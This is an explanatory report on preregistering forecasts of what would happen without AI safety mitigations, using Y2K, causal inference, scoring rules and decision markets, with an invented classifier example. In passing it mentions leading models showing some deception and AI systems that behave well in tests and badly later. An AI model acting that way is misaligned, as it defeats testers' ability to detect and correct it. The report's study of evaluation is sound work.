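# Preregistering counterfactual predictions so that AI safety outcomes can be scored later

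## Why does an uneventful outcome not show whether AI safety work succeeded?

AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Some AI safety researchers warn that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims could do catastrophic damage.

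If advanced AI arrives and the damage people feared doesn't happen, some will say the danger was never real, and others will say safety work removed it. Funders and governments will respond to the next warning according to which explanation they believe. Preregistering counterfactual predictions is meant to settle part of this dispute. Developers and researchers would write down in advance what they expect to happen if a particular safety measure were missing, so that others could check the record later.

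An uneventful outcome has three broad explanations. Alignment may have been easy enough that the ordinary work of building a usable product was sufficient. It may have been hard, and the people working on it succeeded. Or the danger may have been real and the work did little about it, but the world was lucky, perhaps because the situation that would have triggered a dangerous flaw never arose, or because the one person able to misuse a system never tried. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the outcome alone, as an example with invented numbers shows.

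| Explanation | Chance of catastrophe without the work | Chance of catastrophe with the work | Chance of a quiet outcome with the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment was easy | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Alignment was hard and the work succeeded | 60% | 1% | 99% |
| The danger was real and the world was lucky | 30% | 30% | 70% |

An uneventful outcome had a 99% chance if alignment was easy and a 99% chance if the work succeeded, so that outcome alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation. It is slight evidence against luck, which gave it a 70% chance, but using these figures to credit anyone takes further assumptions. Easy alignment and successful work differ only in the column for a world without the work, which nobody can observe.

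Statements about what would have happened without the safety work are counterfactuals, because they concern a condition that did not hold. Most people would accept an everyday counterfactual such as "If the driver had not braked, the car would have hit the cyclist" because they know a good deal about cars, but nobody knows as much about advanced AI.

The usual mistake in interpreting an uneventful outcome is called the preparedness paradox. Effective preparation limits the damage, and people who judge the danger by the damage conclude that the preparation was unnecessary. A related idea is the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that leads people to act in ways that make it false. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall, the inhabitants repent, and the city stands. But a city also stands if the danger never existed, so a prophet who raised a false alarm could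 equally claim to have saved it.

### The year 2000 problem

The dispute over the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is an example of this difficulty. Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Many people feared that systems across the economy would fail together on 1 January 2000. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) puts the worldwide cost at up to $500 billion.

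Very little happened when the year 2000 arrived. Some Medicare payments came late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. The Senate Special Committee counted hundreds of reported problems but no serious disruption. One of the worse failures came from a faulty Y2K fix, which left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Martyn Thomas, who led consulting teams on Y2K, describes it in a lecture that the post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* quotes.

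There is good evidence that the Y2K bug itself was real, because engineers could trigger it by setting clocks forward. Thomas recounts that Chrysler closed an assembly plant in mid-1997 and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll stopped working. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test on a reactor's computers, which failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. For these systems, the tests were about as close as anyone could get to observing what would have happened without repairs.

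They are much weaker evidence about scale. Staff might have repaired a locked factory fairly quickly after the event, and Quiggin argues that "fix on failure" would have been a cheaper strategy. One of the larger fears, about chips embedded in equipment such as lifts, was also badly overestimated. Projections in late 1998 and early 1999 were that 2–3% of these chips would fail. The Senate Special Committee, which defended the spending, reported that testing in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%.

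People disagree most about the countries that did little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem. In November 1999 a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet Quiggin writes that Y2K problems were insignificant even where people had made little or no effort, and concludes that most of the money spent elsewhere was wasted.

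He also thinks people could have known the answer early. The consultancy Gartner, which had done much to promote concern, expected about 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implies roughly twice as many in 2000. But nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, even though some organisations were poorly prepared, so by his reasoning the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. Thomas, however, cites card terminals that rejected valid cards across Britain in December 1999, for which retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales.

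Defenders of the spending have several replies:

- Poorer countries had less to lose. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, made this point about Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam in a report by Barton for the *New Zealand Herald*.
- Latecomers benefited from other people's repairs. In 1996 the estimated cost was $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected it to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, Thomas says, automated tools brought it down to a few pennies, and suppliers had meanwhile corrected software that everyone used.
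- Some failures stayed hidden. The Senate Special Committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report problems, and that 32 countries, Britain and Germany among them, officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had found many.

Logan's reply works better for Vietnam than for Italy, a rich industrial country. For Italy, the explanation must depend mostly on the spread of repairs developed elsewhere. That seems quite plausible given the fall in repair cost per line of code, but defenders offered it after the fact. The Senate Special Committee called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and then listed possible reasons for it. Anyone who had predicted in 1998 that unprepared countries would be safe because cheap fixes would reach them in time would have had a strong case in 2000.

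The bug was probably real, the repairs probably prevented some failures (Quiggin accepts this for relatively minor ones), and the predictions of general collapse were probably much too pessimistic. It is still unclear whether the United States needed to spend $100 billion on the repairs.

### Why later argument rarely settles the matter

Few commentators changed their position on Y2K immediately afterwards. Quiggin, a sceptic who had written against the official view in 1998 and 1999, reports that officials credited their programmes and sceptics said they had been proved right. He found no serious evaluation after the event. Australia's national effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official account of it was a 17-page report that did not try to weigh costs against benefits. Opinion still drifted towards the sceptics. Of 160 news stories mentioning Y2K in October 2003, more than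 100 treated it as an unfounded scare or as a boom in equipment sales.

Part of the difficulty is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to believe that they expected it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic work on it in 1975. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, describes the bias as trouble recalling one's own earlier predictions. *Counterfactual History* (Tetlock, 2015) recounts a 2005 experiment in which he asked some forecasters to remember what they had predicted and others to think about how events could have gone differently. The forecasters who had imagined alternatives were more aware of their past predictions. With a written record, neither group would have had to rely on memory.

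Besides the problem of memory, people disagree about what would have happened otherwise. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had not been president. Conservatives thought it probably would, while liberals thought it probably would not. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used to measure it. Both sides accepted that Reagan had nearly died in 1981, so they could easily imagine a world without him, but they disagreed about what would have followed. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

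Tetlock also found in 1998 that experts defend failed forecasts by claiming that the predicted event nearly happened. This defence will be hard to judge for AI, because disaster could be avoided by luck and the claim will sometimes be true. It would be far more convincing from someone who had specified beforehand what would count as a near miss.

### Writing the prediction down first

Preregistration means recording a prediction and how it will be judged, in a dated record that can't be changed, before anyone knows the result. A medical team might register that a drug will lower blood pressure within twelve weeks. If the patients' blood pressure stays the same but they sleep better, the team cannot then claim it had set out to test sleep. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that the purpose is to separate predictions from "postdictions", which researchers make after seeing the data. Preregistration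 can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers recommend it overall. AI research venues did not require it when that paper appeared.

Most predictions about AI will be probability forecasts, in the manner of "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow". One common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

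Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

If it rains, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the day stays dry, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. One day is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so graders average over many forecasts. But the formula needs a value for the outcome *o*, and if a developer installs a safeguard, nobody can observe the outcome without it.

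Under the proposal, AI developers and researchers would register two forecasts for each mitigation, which is a specific measure to reduce a harm, such as a safeguard on a model, a training method or a delayed release. The no-mitigation prediction is about what would happen without the measure, and the with-mitigation prediction is about what will happen with it. Judges would later score the parts of these forecasts that events and experiments let them check, and use the results to decide how far to trust the parts about outcomes nobody can observe.

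No single published source appears to set out the full proposal, which combines preregistration, forecasting, and accident reporting that covers near misses as well as disasters. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a related idea, a registry of research protocols, so that negative results are published too. Tetlock has imagined forecasters predicting, just before the invasion of Iraq, what would happen if the United States invaded and what would happen if it stayed out. The closest proposal is probably Abaluck's (2026) *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, whose sample forecast concerns a disaster after a company deploys a model without specific safeguards that the forecast names. However, Abaluck wants such forecasts to trigger regulation before the harm occurs, and does not propose using them to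 assign credit afterwards.

### The sceptic's view

A sceptic may think that AI safety researchers are preparing to claim credit for something that would have happened anyway. The best-developed version of this view is an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity and the internet. The essay describes catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks it covers, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research might show this.

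The argument depends on how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal them. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted such a system with important decisions. Firms have commercial reasons to shut down poorly controlled AI, because it makes too many errors to be good business. The essay gives the example of self-driving car companies, where Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

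This depends on flaws showing up while the stakes are low. It would not catch a system that behaved well in tests and badly later. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that leading models already show some deception, but treats it as an engineering problem for developers to handle through testing and monitoring. People who expect AI to become much more capable than its testers will find that too hopeful, and this is probably the main disagreement between the two sides.

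Even so, the commercial argument exposes a gap in the proposal. The sceptic accepts that engineers do plenty of successful work to control AI, but says they would have done it anyway. A safeguard could then prevent real harm while the people who campaigned for it deserve no credit, because the firm would have installed it to keep its customers. A forecast of what happens without the safeguard cannot show whether the campaigners made a difference. That would require a separate forecast of what the firm would have built if nobody had pressed it.

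Companies also have less commercial reason to prevent harm when customers cannot see the danger or trace the harm to its source. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that competition has often driven safety standards down, as in steamboats and meatpacking, until regulation made companies bear the costs. It adds that market forces were arguably not enough in social media, where harms are very hard to attribute to a product. A rare AI catastrophe might resemble the harms of social media more than a car crash. Sceptics who think firms would guard against such a catastrophe unprompted could register that prediction too.

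## What must a prediction about the world without a mitigation contain?

Suppose an AI developer registers the sentence "Without our safeguards, misuse would be severe." The sentence is dated and nobody can change it, but it is almost useless as a prediction because the developer hasn't named the safeguards, specified a period, or said how much harm counts as severe. The developer can cite even a few cases of misuse as proof of the danger, or credit the safeguards if there are none.

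A usable entry specifies the mitigation, what would replace it, the users and dates covered, and the outcome. It also includes indicators, which are observable results short of the harm itself, and probabilities with and without the mitigation, along with the reasoning behind them. Finally, it identifies who will judge the entry, how they will judge it, and which results would count against the prediction. Most of this only takes care, but deciding what would replace the mitigation is harder because "without the mitigation" can mean several things.

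### What "without" can mean

A hypothetical developer has a model that can help people break into computer systems. The developer has three safeguards: it trained the model to refuse such requests, it bans accounts that keep making them, and it runs a classifier (a second program that reads each request and blocks dangerous ones). The developer wants to predict what would happen over six months without the classifier.

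Suppose *n* people will seriously try to use the model for an attack, and each has a chance *q* of shutting down some organisation's service for a day. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such outage is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With invented values for *n* and *q*, the answer depends heavily on what the developer means:

| Situation | Serious attempts (*n*) | Chance that each succeeds (*q*) | Chance of at least one outage |
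|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier stays on | 40 | 0.1% | 4% |
| A rival's weaker classifier replaces it | 40 | 0.2% | 8% |
| Last year's keyword filter replaces it | 40 | 0.3% | 11% |
| Nothing replaces it, and the other safeguards stay | 40 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Nothing replaces it, and more people try | 80 | 0.5% | 33% |
| The developer removes all three safeguards | 40 | 3% | 70% |

An author could make the classifier look more important by quoting the 70%, but that figure reflects all three safeguards. The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to switch the classifier off needs the 18%, while someone asking whether it was worth building needs the 11%, because the developer would otherwise have kept the old filter. For assigning credit later, last year's practice is probably the best default, because a sceptic who thinks firms would have installed some protection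 anyway will not accept a comparison with no safeguards.

People would also react to the change. More attackers might try the model once word spread that the classifier was off, which is how the 18% becomes 33%. A regulator might order the developer to withdraw the model, and the risk would fall. Rivals might drop their own classifiers to save money. An author can't forecast all of these reactions, but can state which ones the forecast includes.

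Researchers who study cause and effect have a notation that helps here. They write *Y*(1) for the outcome with a measure and *Y*(0) for the outcome without it. In the example, *Y* is 1 if an outage happens during the six months and 0 if none does. If nothing replaces the classifier and nobody reacts, the developer's two forecasts are

P(*Y*(1) = 1) = 4%

P(*Y*(0) = 1) = 18%

The difference, 14 percentage points, is the benefit the developer claims for the classifier. Since the classifier stays on, nobody will see *Y*(0).

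Three safeguards need three places in the brackets. *Y*(1,1,1) is the outcome with all of them, *Y*(0,1,1) is the outcome with only the classifier missing, and *Y*(0,0,0) is the outcome with none. Suppose that removing any single safeguard would raise the risk from 4% to 18%, and removing all three would raise it to 70%. The three single increases add up to 42 points, but the combined increase is 66 points because no safeguard is left to make up for the missing ones. Adding up the effects of single removals can therefore understate the value of overlapping safeguards.

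In *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl (2013) use a firing squad as an example. A captain gives the signal, and several riflemen, including one called Bob, fire at a prisoner. If Bob had not fired, the prisoner would still have died. If we test each rifleman's effect by supposing that only he had not fired, none of them made a difference, although together they killed the man.

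Adding up the effects of measures each introduced alone produces the opposite error, overstating their combined effect. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked experienced forecasters in August 2020 how various policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19, and graded the forecasters against one another. The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save over 40,000 lives in 2020, fewer than the sum of their forecasts for the three measures separately. If people already wear masks, keeping them apart prevents fewer infections.

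The forecasters also estimated what each policy would add to the measures already in place. They gave a federal ban on gatherings of more than 50 people one of the smallest effects. Karger and colleagues point out that this ban may achieve little when local bans and people's own caution have already made large gatherings rare. A small estimated effect for one AI safeguard could likewise mean that other safeguards already prevent the same harm, so an entry should list the safeguards that stay in place.

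### Conditional and causal forecasts

If Bob alone had held his fire, the prisoner would still have died. Balke and Pearl reach this answer in three steps. They use the known facts to infer that the captain gave the signal to shoot, set Bob's action to "did not fire" while leaving everything before it unchanged, and then work out what follows. Someone who hears that Bob did not fire would normally conclude instead that the captain signalled for the prisoner's release and that the prisoner is alive. That is a reasonable inference from news about Bob, but it is the wrong answer to the counterfactual question.

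A conditional forecast describes what we should expect if we learn that the mitigation is absent, while a causal forecast describes what would happen if someone removed it without changing its causes. The two forecasts can support opposite conclusions.

Karger and colleagues explain this with forecasts of deaths if the government mandates masks and deaths if it does not. Governments may be most likely to mandate masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is convinced that mandates save lives could still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one. The difference between the two forecasts is therefore not a reliable estimate of the mandate's effect.

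In an invented example with the same result, a mild epidemic and a severe one are equally likely. Without a mandate, the mild one would kill 200,000 people and the severe one 400,000. A mandate would reduce either toll by 10%. The government imposes a mandate in 90% of severe epidemics and 10% of mild ones.

| Forecast | With a mandate | Without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: what we expect on learning the government's choice | 342,000 deaths | 220,000 deaths |
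| Causal: what we expect if the choice is imposed regardless of severity | 270,000 deaths | 300,000 deaths |

The conditional forecasts are correct, but anyone who subtracted one from the other would conclude that masks kill 122,000 people. The causal forecasts give the true effect, an average of 30,000 lives saved.

For AI, the error will often make safeguards look pointless. A developer is most likely to release a model without a classifier when tests have found the model fairly harmless, so models without classifiers may cause less harm than models with them. Comparing past releases would not fix this. Balke and Pearl criticise economists for similarly estimating the effect of taxes from past data, even though governments set those taxes in response to economic conditions at the time.

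Karger and colleagues' remedy is to ask about immediate implementation. Forecasters estimate deaths if the government imposes the mandate now, holding all else equal in the short run, and separately give a baseline forecast. They no longer have to think about the political circumstances in which a mandate would pass. Immediacy matters because someone asked in March 2020 about a mandate starting in March 2021 would have to imagine every state the epidemic might be in by then and estimate the effect in each.

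An ordinary forecast of deaths can also be a misleading baseline, because it already includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy later. Karger and colleagues mention the option of adding a third forecast, for the case where the government does not implement the policy immediately. AI developers, by contrast, usually plan to use the mitigation, so an ordinary forecast of misuse already assumes it will probably be in place. It is safer to ask for two explicit forecasts, one assuming the classifier runs from the release date and one assuming the developer switches it off that day and changes nothing else.

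"All else equal" is a reasonable assumption for the first day without a mitigation but a poor one after six months, because attackers will have noticed by then that the mitigation is missing. I don't expect any wording of the prediction to remove this problem.

 An author can still register the 18% as the main forecast and the 33% as a separate one that allows for more attempts.

### The entry, repaired

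The developer could replace "Without our safeguards, misuse would be severe" with the following entry, registered on 1 February 2027 for a model due out on 1 March. The model and the figures are invented.

| Part | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Mitigation | Version 3 of the classifier that blocks requests for help breaking into computer systems |
| What replaces it | Nothing. Refusal training and account bans stay as they are on 1 March 2027 |
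| Population and period | All accounts with access to the model, 1 March to 31 August 2027 |
| Outcome | At least one attack, carried out with the model's help, that stops an organisation's service for 24 hours or more |
| Indicators | In tests ending on 15 February, the model breaks into at least 60 of 200 practice systems with the classifier off and at most 12 with it on. Reviewers find about 40 serious attempts in the logs for the six months |
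| Probabilities | 18% without the classifier, 4% with it |
| Reasoning | About 40 serious attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success without the classifier and 0.1% with it |
| Method and judge | Three named reviewers from outside the company decide by majority before 31 October 2027, using the logs and public incident reports |
| What would count against the author | Fewer than 20 break-ins with the classifier off, or fewer than 10 serious attempts |

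The prediction includes indicators because an outage is unlikely even without the classifier, so reviewers would learn little from six months without one. The reasoning lets them check each part of the forecast separately. If they find 10 serious attempts instead of 40, the same formula gives a 5% risk without the classifier and 1% with it, and the claimed benefit falls from 14 percentage points to 4. People whom the classifier deterred from trying could be missing from the logs, so the developer should say beforehand how it will allow for them.

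The 0.5% is the weakest figure. The tests support the claim that the classifier cuts successful attacks to a fifth, but breaking into a practice system is much easier than shutting down a real organisation for a day. The developer would have to defend the 0.5% using records of past attacks, and a critic could register a different number.

The definition of the outcome also favours the developer, because it counts only attacks that use this model. If an attacker gives up on this model and succeeds with a rival's, the classifier looks effective even though the victim is no better off. A second forecast covering attacks with any company's model would correct for this, but the reviewers would find it much harder to judge.

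Exact wording makes later evidence easier to use. Karger and colleagues' forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders work. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because the order in the forecasting exercise was stricter than many that American authorities issued. The developer names the classifier's version because an entry about "a classifier" would lead to the same dispute.

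### Does registration change what people report?

Medicine offers some evidence that it does. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

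Registration may explain the drop. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which they might have reported as the main result if they had not already declared one. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, and found that the earlier and later trials used placebos about equally often.

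But registration, like mask mandates, arrived along with other changes. Around 2000, ordinary heart care also improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

Results from psychology are less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects.

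The difference may come from how closely anyone checks the entries. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and request changes to almost all of them. Researchers cannot alter or withdraw a plan once testing starts. Experiments from this registry supported 16% of their hypotheses, against 46.6% for unregistered experiments in the same journals. The studies were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so more careful researchers may have been more likely to register. Even so, an AI registry would probably need someone to screen submissions and reject vague ones like "misuse would be severe."

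Someone also has to compare the entry with what its author later claims. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, tried to do this for 38 preregistered plans from a leading psychology journal. They had to set aside 11 because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size. In 24 of the remaining 27 studies, the researchers had departed from their plan without fully disclosing the changes. Many departures were small, but 13 studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis.

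Medical researchers also change what they measure. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined earlier reviews covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29–37% had a mismatch between the registered and published main outcomes. That estimate includes changes that researchers disclosed, which are less worrying. In one case, researchers registered sharpness of vision after six months and then reported how many people became short-sighted over three years. An AI developer could make a similar switch by registering a forecast about outages and later reporting the number of requests its classifier blocked.

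AI experiments give researchers even more room to choose. Vaccaro warns in *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers can run these experiments cheaply and evaluate them in many ways, which makes it easy to keep searching for a setup that gives the desired result. The developer in the example could repeat its 200 tests with different instructions until the model broke into 60 systems. To prevent this, the developer would also have to register the instructions and the number of runs.

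It's also unclear when an AI developer should have to register. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) notes that a medical trial has an obvious deadline, before the first patient is treated, while research on language-processing software has none. A researcher can explore the data, find a hypothesis that works, and only then register it. A developer will usually have tested its model for months before release, and may already know that the model can break into 70 of the 200 practice systems when it registers a prediction of at least 60. The entry should therefore list the relevant tests the developer has already run and their results, even if some details have to stay sealed for a while.

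## How can a prediction be scored if the world it describes never happens?

The developer in the invented example registered an 18% chance of an outage without its classifier and a 4% chance with it. If the classifier runs for the whole six months, reviewers can score only the 4% prediction. The developer could have registered 90% instead of 18% and received the same score.

The same difficulty arises whenever someone chooses between options. Chen and Kash, in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give the example of a television network, which can count the viewers of the show it airs but not the viewers a rejected show would have had.

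Researchers have several partial solutions. They can occasionally choose the option they expect to be worse, study cases where someone didn't use the measure, build an artificial world and run it with and without the measure, or grade forecasters against one another. The first comes closest to observing the missing outcome, while the last involves no observation of it.

### Leaving the choice to chance

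The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of an outage is 18%, and says so, expects a score of about 0.15. If they say 60%, they expect 0.32, which is worse.

This only works if someone eventually sees the outcome. If the forecasts also influence the decision, a forecaster can gain by lying. Suppose a developer is choosing between an old keyword filter and a new classifier, and will use whichever one the forecaster rates as less likely to allow a minor outage. The forecaster privately puts the risk at 90% with the filter and 50% with the classifier. If she says so, the developer picks the classifier and she expects a Brier score of 0.25, because a 50% event is hard to predict. If she claims that the classifier carries a 95% risk, the developer keeps the filter and she expects a lower, and therefore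 better, score of 0.09. The lie goes undetected because the developer never runs the classifier.

Economists and computer scientists study this problem in decision markets, where people bet on the results of each option and an organiser uses the bets to choose one. Othman and Sandholm (2010) examined the most natural decision rule, choosing the option with the highest forecast chance of success. They showed that a scoring rule can work for a single expert, but only if it is asymmetric. They also proved that in a market with several traders, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

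Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, trace the problem to the same cause, that only forecasts about the chosen option can be checked. Their remedy is to leave the decision partly to chance. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), their theorem says that honesty is strictly the best policy if and only if the organiser decides at random and gives every option some chance of selection. The organiser then divides each score by that chance. If an option had a chance *c* of selection, the score for a forecast *p* about it is

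(*p* − *o*)² ÷ *c* if chance selects the option, and 0 if it does not

Suppose the AI developer commits to a lottery with a 99% chance that the classifier runs and a 1% chance that it stays off for six months. The organiser divides the score for the no-mitigation prediction by 0.01, which multiplies it by 100. If 18% is the true risk, an honest forecaster faces these possibilities:

| Result | Chance | Score for the 18% forecast |
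|---|---|---|
| The classifier runs | 99% | 0 |
| The classifier stays off and there is no outage | 0.82% | 3.24 |
| The classifier stays off and there is an outage | 0.18% | 67.24 |

The average is 0.15, which is what the forecaster would expect if the developer always left the classifier off. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows more generally that a forecaster's expected payoff is the same as from a separate prediction market on each option. The forecaster therefore has as much reason to be honest about the 18% as about the 4%.

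But the score depends heavily on luck. At a penalty of $1,000 a point, this forecaster would occasionally owe $67,240 for a good forecast. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities also expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses. The lottery also produces little evidence. If a registry held 100 entries, each with its own 1% lottery, judges would have a 37% chance of never scoring a no-mitigation prediction.

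The lottery can still be reasonable when the possible harm is small. Leaving the classifier off raises the risk of an outage by 14 percentage points, so a lottery with a 1% chance of leaving it off raises the risk by 0.14 points. If an outage costs $2 million, the lottery costs $2,800 on average. A developer might pay that for honest forecasts, although the organisations at risk should have a say in the decision.

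In this report's first table, which uses invented figures, if alignment was hard, the chance of catastrophe was 60% without safety work and 1% with it. By the same calculation, a lottery with a 1% chance of skipping the work would add 0.59 percentage points to the risk, or about one chance in 170 of a catastrophe. Nobody should accept that in order to grade a forecaster. The developer could cut the chance of skipping the work to one in a million, but the organiser would then have to multiply the score by a million, and the largest penalty in the example would exceed $670 million.

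*Securities Based Decision Markets* also requires forecasters to believe that every option could be carried out. If the lottery selected the release of a dangerous model without safeguards, a responsible developer would refuse. Forecasters would know this in advance, so they would have no incentive to predict that option's outcome accurately.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes a way to avoid the lottery under certain technical conditions. People report their beliefs at the same time, without seeing the reports that the organiser will judge theirs against. Since nobody knows what the combined reports will be, each person still thinks the organiser could choose any option, even if the organiser chooses by a fixed rule. This is unlikely to help with major AI safeguards, because everyone already knows that the developer intends to keep them.

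Developers can learn more by randomising across users, as companies routinely do when they test a new web page. Switching the classifier off for 1% of a million accounts would give 10,000 cases without it. This would work well for something like a filter for rude language, but it works badly against determined attackers, because someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one without the classifier.

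### Learning from cases that went without

Even if no lottery decides who gets a mitigation, some people go without it for their own reasons. These people may differ from everyone else, so scoring no-mitigation predictions on them alone may be misleading.

Suppose 200 companies use the same openly available model, and each decides whether to run a classifier. Half are small firms that attackers rarely target. The other half are attractive targets, and most of them run the classifier.

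| | Low-risk companies | High-risk companies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Go without the classifier | 80 | 20 |
| Of those, suffer a successful attack | 4 | 8 |
| Weight given to each | 1.25 | 5 |
| Attacks after weighting | 5 | 40 |

Among the 100 companies without a classifier, 12 suffered an attack, but this 12% rate understates the risk of going without one because the group contains too few high-risk companies. Only 20% of high-risk companies went without, so an analyst counts each of those five times to stand in for the high-risk companies that ran the classifier. Low-risk companies had an 80% chance of going without, so each one that did counts 1.25 times. After weighting, there are 45 attacks among 200 companies, a risk of 22.5%. A forecast of 22.5% would have looked badly wrong if scored against the unweighted 12%.

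Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, apply the same weighting to forecasting errors. If *e* is a case's chance of going without the measure, the weighted Brier score is

(1/*n*) × the sum of (*p* − *o*)² ÷ *e*

The sum covers only the cases that went without, while *n* counts all cases. Decision markets use the same division. A developer that runs a lottery knows the chance because it set the odds, but an analyst looking at other people's choices has to estimate it.

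Estimating it correctly takes three assumptions:

- Companies with the same recorded characteristics must not differ in some hidden way that affects both their choice and their risk. If firms drop the classifier after private tests show little danger, and the analyst never sees those tests, the weights will be wrong.
- Every kind of company must have some chance of going without. If no high-risk company ever did, there would be nothing to weight.
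- A company's result without the classifier must be the result the prediction is about. This fails if "without" covers several different arrangements, or if one company's choice affects another's risk. Attackers may seek out the companies that have no classifier, and they would have to spread themselves more thinly if nobody had one.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, tested a version of the method for outcomes that develop over time. They used simulated patients so that they could also generate the outcomes that would have occurred if nobody had been treated. When the assumptions held, the weighted scores matched the true scores. Scoring only the untreated patients, without weighting, made a good prediction model look badly calibrated, meaning that its stated risks did not match how often the event occurred. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately broke the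 assumptions, the weighted scores became biased, but they were still less biased than the unweighted ones in 58 of 64 comparisons.

Keogh and van Geloven also applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between January 2014 and April 2019. They wanted to predict each person's chance of dying, or becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years. They counted patients as untreated until the day of their transplant, and gave more weight to those who remained untreated when similar patients did not.

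On average, the model predicted a risk of 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The weighted outcomes were 0.98 times the predicted risk without a transplant and 1.06 times with one, so both averages were about right. The model was much better at ranking patients who had no transplant than those who had one. It gave the higher risk to whichever of two patients deteriorated sooner about 75% of the time when neither had a transplant, but only 56% of the time when both did, compared with 50% for guessing.

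These results look good, but the check on the 54.1% is itself an estimate that depends on the three assumptions, because nobody saw what would have happened to the transplant patients without a transplant. Such checks are rare. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that made counterfactual predictions, and none of the studies had assessed the accuracy of those predictions.

Boyer and colleagues give an example where the assumptions, or the models built on them, probably failed somewhere. They wanted to predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years if nobody took statins, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug. Their data came from 4,149 people in a long-running American study, some of whom started taking statins during it. They compared an ordinary prediction model with one designed for a world without statins, and scored both on four measures where lower is better.

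| Scoring method | Ordinary model | Model designed for no statins |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes, ignoring who took statins | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Estimating the errors from people's characteristics | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Combining the two adjustments | 0.090 | 0.087 |

Without adjustment, both prediction models look more accurate than they probably are, and the ordinary one looks better than the specially designed one. All three adjusted methods put the specially designed model ahead, though two of the gaps are tiny. The adjusted methods should agree with one another but don't, so Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of the models used to make the adjustments is probably wrong. An AI registry that used this approach should therefore report several versions of the score, because a large gap between them would suggest the same problem.

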